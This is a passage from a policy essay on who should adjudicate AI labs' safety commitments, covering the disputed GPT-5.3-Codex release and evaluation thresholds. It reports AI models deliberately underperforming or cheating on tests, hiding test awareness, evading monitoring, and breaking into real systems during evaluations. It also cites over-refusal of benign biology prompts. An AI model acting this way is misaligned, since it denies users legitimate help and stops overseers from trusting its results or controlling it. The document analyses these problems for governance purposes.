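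The United States used this veto to block the reappointment of one member in 2016 and all new appointments from 2017. It had complained for years that the Appellate Body exceeded its authority, treated its own earlier rulings as binding and missed its 90-day deadline. The complaint about the deadline was plainly correct, at least in the body's later years. On December 10, 2019, the terms of two of the three remaining members ended, which left too few to hear new appeals. The last member's term ended in November 2020.

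The World Trade Organization's lower panels continued to decide cases, but a government that lost could appeal and stop the ruling from taking effect. In November 2022, a panel ruled against Indonesia's ban on exporting nickel ore. Indonesia appealed the following month to an appeals court that had no members, which left the ruling without legal force. The European Union and a group of other members had by then agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. That agreement binds only the governments that join it, and the United States, whose refusal to approve new appeals judges had made it necessary, stayed out.

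An adjudicator of AI safety commitments would be just as vulnerable if developers had to approve its members. An outside body could instead fill any seat that stayed empty for, say, 30 days, and judges could stay in office until their successors arrived. Keeping the first ruling in force during an appeal would also stop the losing party from avoiding it by appealing to a court with no judges. Under these rules, the parties would lose a way to remove judges who exceed their authority, so they would need another, such as a fixed procedure for dismissing a judge for misconduct.

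A government can require companies in its territory to accept an adjudicator, whereas no authority could require the United States to accept the Appellate Body. A voluntary scheme can't require this either, and having few companies makes the problem worse. If one of six leading developers left, the scheme would lose a large part of the industry and perhaps the company whose model most needed review. The United States took about three years to disable the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. A company could do the same to an AI adjudicator in months, because a single vacancy might last through an entire model release.

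Developers could also stop a case by withholding evidence, which governments in a trade dispute mostly cannot do. The trade measures at issue are usually published laws, but the evidence about an AI model is inside the company. If an adjudicator's access to that evidence could lapse, as METR's can, a company could leave the judges in office without evidence to examine.

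## Who should decide whether a lab kept its promise?

On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first the company treated as High in cybersecurity. By February 10 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, had accused OpenAI of releasing it without safeguards that its own Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and nobody with the authority to settle the matter has publicly done so.

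### What the clause required

The safeguards are meant to contain a misaligned model, such as one that deceives its developer or sabotages safety research. For models that reach High in cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote, "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". The clause's only condition is "large-scale internal deployment", and it refers to Appendix C.2 for examples. But the neighbouring column, which describes the risk, has a passage beginning "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without a person directing them. According to the passage, a model with both abilities might get around OpenAI's monitoring and so weaken the company's control over every other risk.

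The Midas Project read the clause by itself and concluded that a High rating was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI read the condition in the neighbouring column as applying to the clause too. In its safety report on the model, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and would make this clearer in future versions. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, a spokesperson said that Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts agreed.

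Several outsiders rejected this explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler agreed, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side. A reading from before the dispute is more informative because its author could not have known whom it would help. In April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gave the same interpretation as the Midas Project but qualified it with "probably", and a footnote called the result of a close reading "confusing". The critics' reading was therefore the more natural one, but the ambiguity OpenAI pointed to in February was already in the text.

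Other parts of the framework also favour the critics. A separate table proposes a misalignment report for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any area, and on OpenAI's reading the cybersecurity clause would add little to that. Appendix C.2, which the clause cites, also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that a model is safe. A lack of autonomy could therefore excuse OpenAI on either reading, but on the critics' reading OpenAI had to demonstrate it before using the model widely inside the company, while on its own reading it had no obligation until somebody found that the model had long-range autonomy.

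The burden matters because the evidence was mixed. OpenAI admitted it had no robust tests of long-range autonomy. Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that Codex's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of work. But Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios in a separate test by the security company Irregular.

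OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but it treated the model as lacking autonomy because it had no evidence of autonomy. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, even its own reading would have required the safeguards. Companies have a strong incentive to be less cautious about such findings. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, on the "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

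If the clause applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it complied. It monitored internal use of Codex only after the fact, and acknowledged that this did not provide protection against harm "adequate for a Safeguards Report". It could still have argued that the clause was never a firm promise, since it appears in a column headed "guidelines" and OpenAI's leadership may accept any remaining risk. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about the whole document. But the word "require" is hard to read as a suggestion, and OpenAI's public defence was that it had complied.

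### What has California done since?

In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. It has announced no finding on Codex in the ten months since. In August it opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and on September 29 it served OpenAI with a subpoena. In *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the office said it was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law more broadly. That monitoring may or may not include the Codex complaint.

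In mid-November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. The first page of the state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the July attack fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, which may explain the omission. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards. A court may therefore have to decide whether OpenAI did what it said it would, although the allegations centre on how it tested later models.

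The lawsuit also shows how hard it can be to get evidence from an unwilling company. Bonta's office says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment for *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* but reported no reply. If the allegation is true, even a state that can compel evidence has struggled to get it, and a voluntary panel would need the company to agree to penalties for withholding records.

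After the July attack, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had put the misalignment safeguards in place, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). Nobody had settled that question in February. An earlier ruling might not have prevented the attack, but OpenAI and its critics would at least have known what the clause required.

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of violating the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May to meet SB 53. In the framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was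 confident that it had complied with the law.

### When is an update a new model?

A week after OpenAI released Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer reasoning about hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its safety framework to run new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

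The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google said it had also run further safety evaluations, which had confirmed that it could launch the model safely. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a week later, with its own safety report. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that Google had been relying on the older model's evaluation.

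The timing makes this plausible but does not prove it. Some of Deep Think's gain over the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro may also have come from giving the model more time to reason, rather than from the update. Google's records would show which model ran and which tests staff completed before February 12. If Google did test the new model, it may have kept its promise to evaluate it, even without publishing the results.

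The three accusations contain very different questions:

| Question | Kind of dispute | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Did the Codex safeguards depend on long-range autonomy? | Wording | In the public framework, and perhaps in OpenAI's drafts |
| Did Codex have long-range autonomy? | Measurement | Partly public, mostly at OpenAI |
| Did OpenAI use Codex internally on a large scale? | Recorded fact | At OpenAI |
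| Were its safeguards good enough? | Judgement | Mostly at OpenAI |
| Which model ran the updated Deep Think, and had Google tested it? | Recorded fact | At Google |
| Was Deep Think's improvement "material"? | Wording and measurement | Public scores and Google's own tests |
| Did OpenAI publish risk tiers for its newer models? | Recorded fact | In public safety reports |
| Did its promise to assign tiers include publishing them? | Wording | In the public framework |

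### Three ways to decide the Codex question

Suppose that on February 10 somebody had asked whether OpenAI was in breach on the day it released Codex. The three mechanisms would have handled the question roughly as follows:

| | Escalation game | Token-holder vote | Independent panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The framework, the system card and anything else in public | The same | Also test results, logs of internal use and drafts of the clause |
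| Time | About 12 days in the example below, longer with arbitration | Probably under a week, unless the vote deadlocked | About three weeks for the wording, and perhaps two months or more for autonomy |
| OpenAI's advantage from money | It could outbid a nonprofit | It could buy tokens to block a result | It could hire more lawyers and experts |
| Basis of the result | The last bond, or the arbitrator's view | What voters expected other voters to choose | Written reasons, if the rules required them |

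In the escalation game, suppose a critic with $200,000 opens with a $100 bond and OpenAI replies each time with the minimum, which is double the previous bond. After ten doublings, the critic has put up $136,500. OpenAI then posts $204,800, and the critic cannot afford the next bond of $409,600. Unless somebody pays for arbitration, OpenAI wins after 12 days without anyone having interpreted the clause. It gets back nearly all of its own $273,000 and takes most of the critic's money. If somebody does pay for arbitration, the result depends on whether the arbitrator can interpret a safety framework, and the bonds have mainly added cost and delay.

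Token holders could at least reject OpenAI's interpretation without outbidding the company. But they would read the same two public documents as everyone else, and they would have a financial reason to predict each other's votes. Many might follow the company's note about what it had meant, as Polymarket's voters may have followed the bulletin about Strategy's bitcoin. Others might vote for the plain wording because they expected it to win. If the vote split and no answer reached UMA's 65 percent threshold, OpenAI could carry on as before.

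A panel could check OpenAI's claim about its intentions by reading internal records, which neither bonds nor votes would give anyone access to. If emails from April 2025 showed staff already treating autonomy as a condition, the company's account would be believable, though critics could still object that it had published something different. If the condition first appeared in January 2026, as the test results for Codex came in, the panel would have good reason to disregard it. The panel could also ask the Safety Advisory Group why it accepted weak evidence about autonomy.

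An independent panel is therefore the best choice for the Codex dispute. Based on the public evidence, it would probably find that the clause applied and that OpenAI had not shown the model lacked autonomy. Internal test results could change the second finding. For the case to have consequences under SB 53, the panel would also need to confirm which published document was legally binding in February.

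None of the three mechanisms would have delayed the release, because outsiders learned of the problem from a report OpenAI published on release day. But the wording had been public since April 2025, and at least one reader had noticed it was unclear. A panel that accepted requests for interpretation could have settled what the wording meant months before Codex existed, when neither side knew which answer would help it. OpenAI could then have prepared the safeguards or openly changed the policy.

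### The case for staking

The Midas Project's complaint is the best argument for staking. The group had to ask an official who had no duty to answer, and after ten months there is still no public decision. On a staked system, anyone who could pay the first bond could open the question and start a time limit for answering it. Even a wrong answer would have come in weeks, and critics could have responded to it.

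Staking also avoids the problem of developers influencing who judges them. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of its Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms, and an industry panel could end up with judges every developer is comfortable with. Token holders do not need OpenAI's approval, and the company cannot decline to reappoint them.

A bond also requires critics to put money behind an accusation. Without one, critics can damage a company's reputation with a public post, and companies can just as easily declare themselves "confident". A critic who stakes $20,000 on a claim shows some belief in it. The stake would also show how strongly OpenAI believed its interpretation, if the sum were large enough for the company to care about.

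But no single bond amount would work for both sides. Gallagher puts OpenAI's valuation at $730 billion, so a sum that would bankrupt a small nonprofit is trivial to the company. A large bond from OpenAI might show only that it wanted to end the dispute.

An employee who has seen the autonomy tests could profit from betting on whether the lab kept its promise. One reason to allow such bets is that they might push the result towards the truth. But an employee who discovers a breach could also keep quiet until a question opens and then bet on it, when a prompt report to the attorney general might have led to a repair. Someone responsible for a safeguard could even leave it out and profit by betting that the lab broke its promise.

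Honest outsiders would also have reason to stay away. Suppose a critic is 75 percent sure of a breach. Uninformed people bet against the accusation 30 percent of the time, whether or not it is true. An insider bets against it only if it is false, and then half of the time. If someone bets against the accusation, the chance that it is true falls to about 58 percent, because the opponent may be an insider. That is below the two thirds needed to justify another bond, so the critic should withdraw even though the accusation is probably correct.

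Token holders also have no authority to decide what a company's promise means. A court gets that authority from the law, and an arbitrator usually gets it from the parties' agreement. A developer that never agreed to the vote could treat the result as nonbinding. An agreement could make the vote binding, but the voters would still give no reasons, so nobody would know how to apply their answer to the next model. A panel also needs authority from the developer's consent or a law, but it can explain what a clause means in a way that governs later cases.

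Staking makes more sense for the accusation about risk tiers. Anyone can check the published reports for the ratings, so a false answer would be easy to challenge. A staked system could confirm within days that OpenAI had not published them, and leave a panel to decide whether the company had promised to.

### Using deposits without letting them decide

The small complaint deposit suggested earlier keeps the useful part of staking. Returning it unless the complaint is frivolous protects critics who bring a serious case and lose. Suppose the deposit is $5,000, and a careful critic has a 40 percent chance of losing but only a 2 percent chance that the panel finds the complaint frivolous. Forfeiting the deposit after every loss would cost the critic $2,000 on average, compared with $100 if only frivolous complaints led to forfeiture.

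A rich competitor might gladly pay $5,000 to distract a rival. The panel could double a complainant's deposit after each frivolous case, so that ten such cases would cost about $5.1 million in total. Repeat abusers would then face rising bonds, as in an escalation game, while first-time complainants would pay only the basic amount. The panel would have to watch for competitors filing through front organisations. It should waive the deposit for employees, who already risk their jobs.

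The developer should put up much more money. It could place the money with an independent holder before releasing a model, and lose some or all of it if the panel finds a breach. Suppose skipping a safeguard saves the company $20 million by avoiding a delay, and there is a 25 percent chance that someone complains and the panel finds the breach. Skipping the safeguard would then lose the company money on average only if the penalty were more than $80 million.

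An $80 million deposit need not be expensive for a leading developer. If the money would otherwise earn 5 percent a year, locking it up costs $4 million a year, or much less if the company keeps the interest. Smaller developers would need smaller deposits, based on what they would gain by breaking the promise. The amount forfeited should also depend on the breach, with a smaller penalty for a report three days late than for a missing safeguard. For Codex, a panel might reduce the penalty because OpenAI disclosed its interpretation on the day of release.

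The choice of who receives the forfeited money could distort the rulings. A panel that kept the money would profit from finding breaches, and a critic who received all of it might bring weak cases in the hope of a settlement. The scheme could repay the critic's reasonable costs, add a modest fixed reward and send the rest to a public research fund that neither side controls. The main difference from a bond in an escalation game is that the deposit would not give the developer more influence over the ruling.

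Large deposits would still give companies another reason to make vague promises. Gallagher reports that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework that defined risk tiers but attached no binding safeguards to them. A company could stake a deposit on a framework like that with little risk of losing it. The deposit should therefore cover the specific commitments the company advertises to the public, including those in its voluntary policy.

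### Should unclear promises count against the company?

Courts sometimes read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, especially in insurance, where customers cannot negotiate the wording. This reasoning fits safety frameworks well. OpenAI wrote the Codex clause without input from its critics, had ten months to clarify it, and benefited from the ambiguity when it released Codex. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear rules before the release.

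There are good reasons for caution. A framework is not usually a bargain with the public, and a company may write something unclear by accident while trying to be more specific than the law requires. Courts tend to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour, because people should know what the law forbids before the state punishes them. SB 53's penalties are civil, so that principle applies less strongly, but OpenAI could fairly object to a large fine based on a doubtful reading. A harsh rule would also reward companies that promised less.

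A panel could avoid most of these problems by interpreting an unclear promise against the company that wrote it only as a last resort, after considering the rest of the document and the drafting records. It could then require the safeguards from that point on without penalising the company for the past. If the company ignored the ruling, the panel could take its deposit. A company could avoid the rule by publishing a clarification or asking for an interpretation before it had the model's test results. OpenAI's note about Codex would count for later models, but it came too late to change what the company had to do on February 5.

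The same rule would help with Google's promise to evaluate a "material increase in performance". Google could define the phrase in advance, for instance by naming tests and the gains on them that count as material. If it did not, the panel could treat a gain like Deep Think's as material and require Google to show that it had evaluated the updated model.

An outside body could also write standard definitions so that companies don't have to choose their own. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that public companies follow and a federal regulator oversees the board. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argues that AI changes too quickly for policymakers to set the best technical standards. Defining terms such as "large-scale internal deployment" would be a smaller task than setting those standards, and the body could revise its definitions each year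 without applying the changes to disputes already under way.

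## Who should decide whether a model crossed an evaluation threshold?

Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model can solve 50 percent of a certain type of hacking task. The developer tests its new model on 100 of these tasks, and the model solves 46. The developer announces that the model is below the threshold.

The model would probably have scored slightly differently on another set of 100 tasks. Allowing for that, the 95 percent interval for its true success rate runs from about 37 to 56 percent, which includes the threshold. If every true rate seemed equally likely before the test, there is now about a 21 percent chance that the model has crossed it.

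The verdict therefore depends on who must prove what. A critic who has to show that the model probably crossed will lose, because 21 percent is well below half. But if the developer has to show with 95 percent confidence that the model is below 50 percent, the developer loses, because it would have needed a score of 41 or lower. Longer tests narrow the range of scores in which neither side can prove its case:

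| Tasks in the test | Developer can prove "below 50%" | Neither can prove its case | Critic can prove "above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 or fewer solved | 11 to 19 | 20 or more |
| 100 | 41 or fewer | 42 to 58 | 59 or more |
| 1,000 | 473 or fewer | 474 to 526 | 527 or more |

The burden of proof also affects how carefully companies test. If critics must prove a crossing, a short test helps the developer, because even 19 tasks solved out of 30 would not be enough proof. If the developer must prove that the model is below the threshold, it has a reason to pay for a longer test. A model that kept solving 46 percent of tasks would pass only after about 420 tasks.

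### What could move the score?

The interval allows for luck in the choice of tasks but not for how the developer ran the test, which can matter more. Suppose the model tried each task once, and each further try would have a 10 percent chance of success on each of the 54 tasks it failed. One more try would raise the expected score to about 51, and three more would raise it to about 61. Whether those extra tries should count depends on the danger, because a hacker can often try again with almost no effort, while a failed laboratory procedure can waste weeks. The framework should state the number of attempts before anyone runs the test.

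Better tools and a larger computing budget can also raise a score. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, people could spend two to three hours designing RNA sequences, while the model had two hours of tool use and one million tokens (the units of text it reads and writes). *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, estimates that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. At the price it gives, $50 per million tokens, a run with ten times the budget would cost about $500 in tokens, which would be worth paying before concluding that the model can't do the task.

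A model that recognises a test may also behave differently. If the model in the example deliberately failed one in ten of the tasks it could solve, its real score would be about 51. Cheating, by contrast, raises the measured score. If six of the 46 solutions came from exploiting flaws in the test, the real score would be 40, which is low enough for the developer to prove its case.

Evaluators can look for both problems. When METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5, it had AI review the model's written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also exposed many cases of cheating. But a model may be aware of a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

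### Safeguards without proof

Companies sometimes apply safeguards to any model they cannot show to be below a threshold. OpenAI used this "cannot rule out" rule when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* reports that Anthropic activated stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without being certain that the model had reached the threshold.

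In the example, the rule would require safeguards at a score of 42, not 50. It would also change the question from whether the model can do something dangerous to whether the developer has shown that it can't. A judge can often answer the second question without knowing the answer to the first, and so can decide quickly.

The rule makes sense when leaving out a needed safeguard would do much more damage than adding an unnecessary one. Suppose unnecessary safeguards would cost $5 million in lost sales and frustrated users, while releasing a model above the threshold without safeguards would cause $100 million of harm on average. The safeguards are worth having if the chance that the model is above the threshold is more than 5 percent, and in the example it is 21 percent.

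However, when uncertainty leads to unnecessary safeguards, models can refuse harmless questions from researchers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, regularly gives AI models a set of 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that an Anthropic model answered only about 37 percent of the benign prompts until early November, when the figure rose to about 57 percent.

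The rule also leaves room for argument, because no test can rule a capability out completely and someone has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. If the framework doesn't set that limit, the developer can decide whether a 21 percent chance counts as "ruled out" based on how expensive the safeguards would be. A framework should state the confidence it requires and apply it to every threshold, or explain the exceptions.

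### Two judgements about biology

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

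In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching CB-1 but not CB-2. According to its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for its Fable models.

The two thresholds seem to have different burdens of proof. At the lower one, Anthropic treats a model as having the capability when the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. At the higher one, it decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short, though "with some uncertainty". Under a strict "cannot rule out" rule, that uncertainty might have meant that the model crossed the threshold. The difference may have had little practical effect, because Anthropic had already deployed protective measures for both thresholds with the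 earlier Mythos 5, according to gentic.news.

In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's description of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to complete a difficult scientific task with the model's help. One scenario involved bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and the other involved rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model.

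Those figures suggest a large improvement, but other evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion. No report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also cited research that was only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic therefore had to decide whether the time saved mattered more than the model's poor judgement, and its policy had no formula for deciding this.

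Mowshowitz agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but asked how high the numbers would have had to be for it to do so. He described such decisions as "a function of vibes", although he thought most of them were good. He worried more that each model would look only modestly better than the last until, one day, a new one was suddenly much more dangerous. He wrote, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

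*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* similarly accepts the conclusion about the earlier model but criticises the method. It notes that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in the most important assessments, and that only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. Anthropic had given outside testers access for other risks, such as autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of this one. Both outside readers relied on the evidence Anthropic chose to publish, so their agreement is weaker support for the conclusion than it appears.

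### What does direct evidence cost?

The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices do dangerous laboratory work is to give some of them the model and measure the results. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked on harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people judging the results did not know which group each sample came from.

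Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6 percent). In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the group without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could have been anything from a 26 percent reduction to more than a doubling.

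The trial had the same problem as the 46 tasks, at far greater expense. Each participant was scheduled for 39 four-hour sessions, or almost 24,000 hours across all participants. At an assumed $25 an hour, their pay alone would come to about $600,000. The trial was still too small, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it.

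The result also comes from older models, so it is weak evidence about Mythos 5.2. The trial ended on August 22, 2025, and the paper appeared in February 2026. For most of the trial, the newest models available to participants were models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 arrived only 15 days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models.

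Cheaper tests can give very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Both results can be right, since answering a question about a procedure is easier than carrying it out. But a company and its critic could each cite the result that favors their side, so they need to agree on which kind of test counts before either knows the results.

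### Models are outgrowing the tests

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in August 2026. METR has since added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

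The time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow from 27 hours to 40 hours, a full working week, in about two months. A panel that took that long to study one model could be ruling just as the model's successor crossed the threshold.

Harder tests are also expensive. Having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. Once a model beats everyone available for comparison, a test can show that it is at least as good as they are, but not the limit of its ability.

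Some important abilities can't be graded against an answer key. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A developer could cite these results as evidence that its model cannot do research on its own, while a critic could cite the 27-hour figure. Someone has to decide how much each kind of task matters to the danger in question.

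Even on tasks with clear answers, the final number depends on how researchers analyse the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake whose correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 percent. If the threshold were 16 hours, a correction of that size could lower a model's estimated time horizon from 18 hours to 14.4 and reverse a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

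*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR's data are therefore much better evidence that models are improving fast than that a particular model has crossed a particular threshold.

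Equal steps on the scale may not mean equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could carry a model past several thresholds in that range, so a company should check for ranges of nearly equal difficulty before choosing its thresholds.

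### What can people check mechanically?

Logs can show which version of a model the developer tested, how many attempts it allowed and whether it switched off the safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's disclosure that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about 11 months. A non-expert could count those exchanges from the records, but deciding how dangerous it was to have the filters off takes expertise.

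Records help only if somebody reads them. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began reviewing existing transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. It published them nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. An adjudicator could require a search like this after every major test, with an AI system reading all the transcripts and people checking whatever it flags.

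Scoring can also be checked mechanically. If a developer saves the model's answers, an outsider can rerun the scoring code and compare the totals. If the totals for 100 tasks differ, the two sides can compare the whole list of scores, or use repeated halving to find the first disagreement in about seven rounds. But rerunning the code would not have revealed METR's modelling mistake, because faulty code gives the same wrong result every time, so somebody also has to question the method.

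Running the model again is a stronger check than recalculating its score, since a new run can expose invented or selectively reported answers. But SecureBio found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. If the model in the example had a 46 percent chance of succeeding at each task, independently of the others, two honestly reported runs would differ by 14 points or more about one time in 20. The rules should therefore set in advance how large a difference counts as suspicious. They should also require the developer to keep the exact model and settings.

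### What should go to a panel?

An expert panel should decide whether the developer tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, whether the test resembles the real danger, and how to weigh conflicting evidence. In the case of Mythos 5.2, for example, the panel could have asked whether a skilled user could correct the model's poor judgement. If a user could, the low feasibility scores would be much less reassuring.

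The panel would need to use the model with its safeguards off, choose some of its own tests, and order more computing time if the developer had allowed too little. It would also need the private results and answers to its questions. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that SecureBio has already assessed an Anthropic Risk Report in roughly this way, and recommends similar reviews for every major model. The panel would need far better access than auditors get in today's audits, which are at the lowest assurance level described above.

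An outside evaluator can test a model without deciding whether it crossed a threshold. METR (2026) had ten business days to test Opus 5.5 on five tasks, and Anthropic then described the findings as consistent with its view that the model had not crossed the AI research threshold. But METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold". A panel would have to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

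Whoever decides whether a model crossed a threshold would often have to do so without certainty. When METR assessed AI's effect on Anthropic's research in October, much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine them. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI had sped up the research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three, and the threshold was two. He accepted Anthropic's decision about biology but objected to its decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. A rule about which side loses when the evidence is unclear would have settled that disagreement, while more access to the evidence might not have.

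The safeguards should stay on while the panel works, unless the developer's evidence is strong enough to rule out a crossing. That would remove most of the developer's benefit from delay. The panel should also have a deadline of a few weeks, after which the developer's claim of safety fails if it is still unproven. A developer may object that this is unfair when the panel is slow, so the scheme should have enough experts on call to meet the deadline.

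### Does a staked crowd add anything?

A crowd adds very little when the evidence is hazardous or secret. Token holders could not judge the reports from Anthropic's biology exercise without reading them, and publishing them could spread the knowledge the threshold is meant to contain.

Members of the public can't test the disputed ability themselves either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable, which is available to everyone, has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Organisations must apply for access to Mythos. Anyone without access to Mythos who wanted to prove that the model had crossed CB-2 would first have to get around those safeguards.

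Paying people to prove that a model can help build weapons would be dangerous. Suppose a market offered $1 million to anyone who could show that a public model helps design a new biological weapon. The most convincing evidence would be a workable design, so the prize would reward people for creating one. A company can offer rewards for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, but researchers should report them privately to people who know how to handle them.

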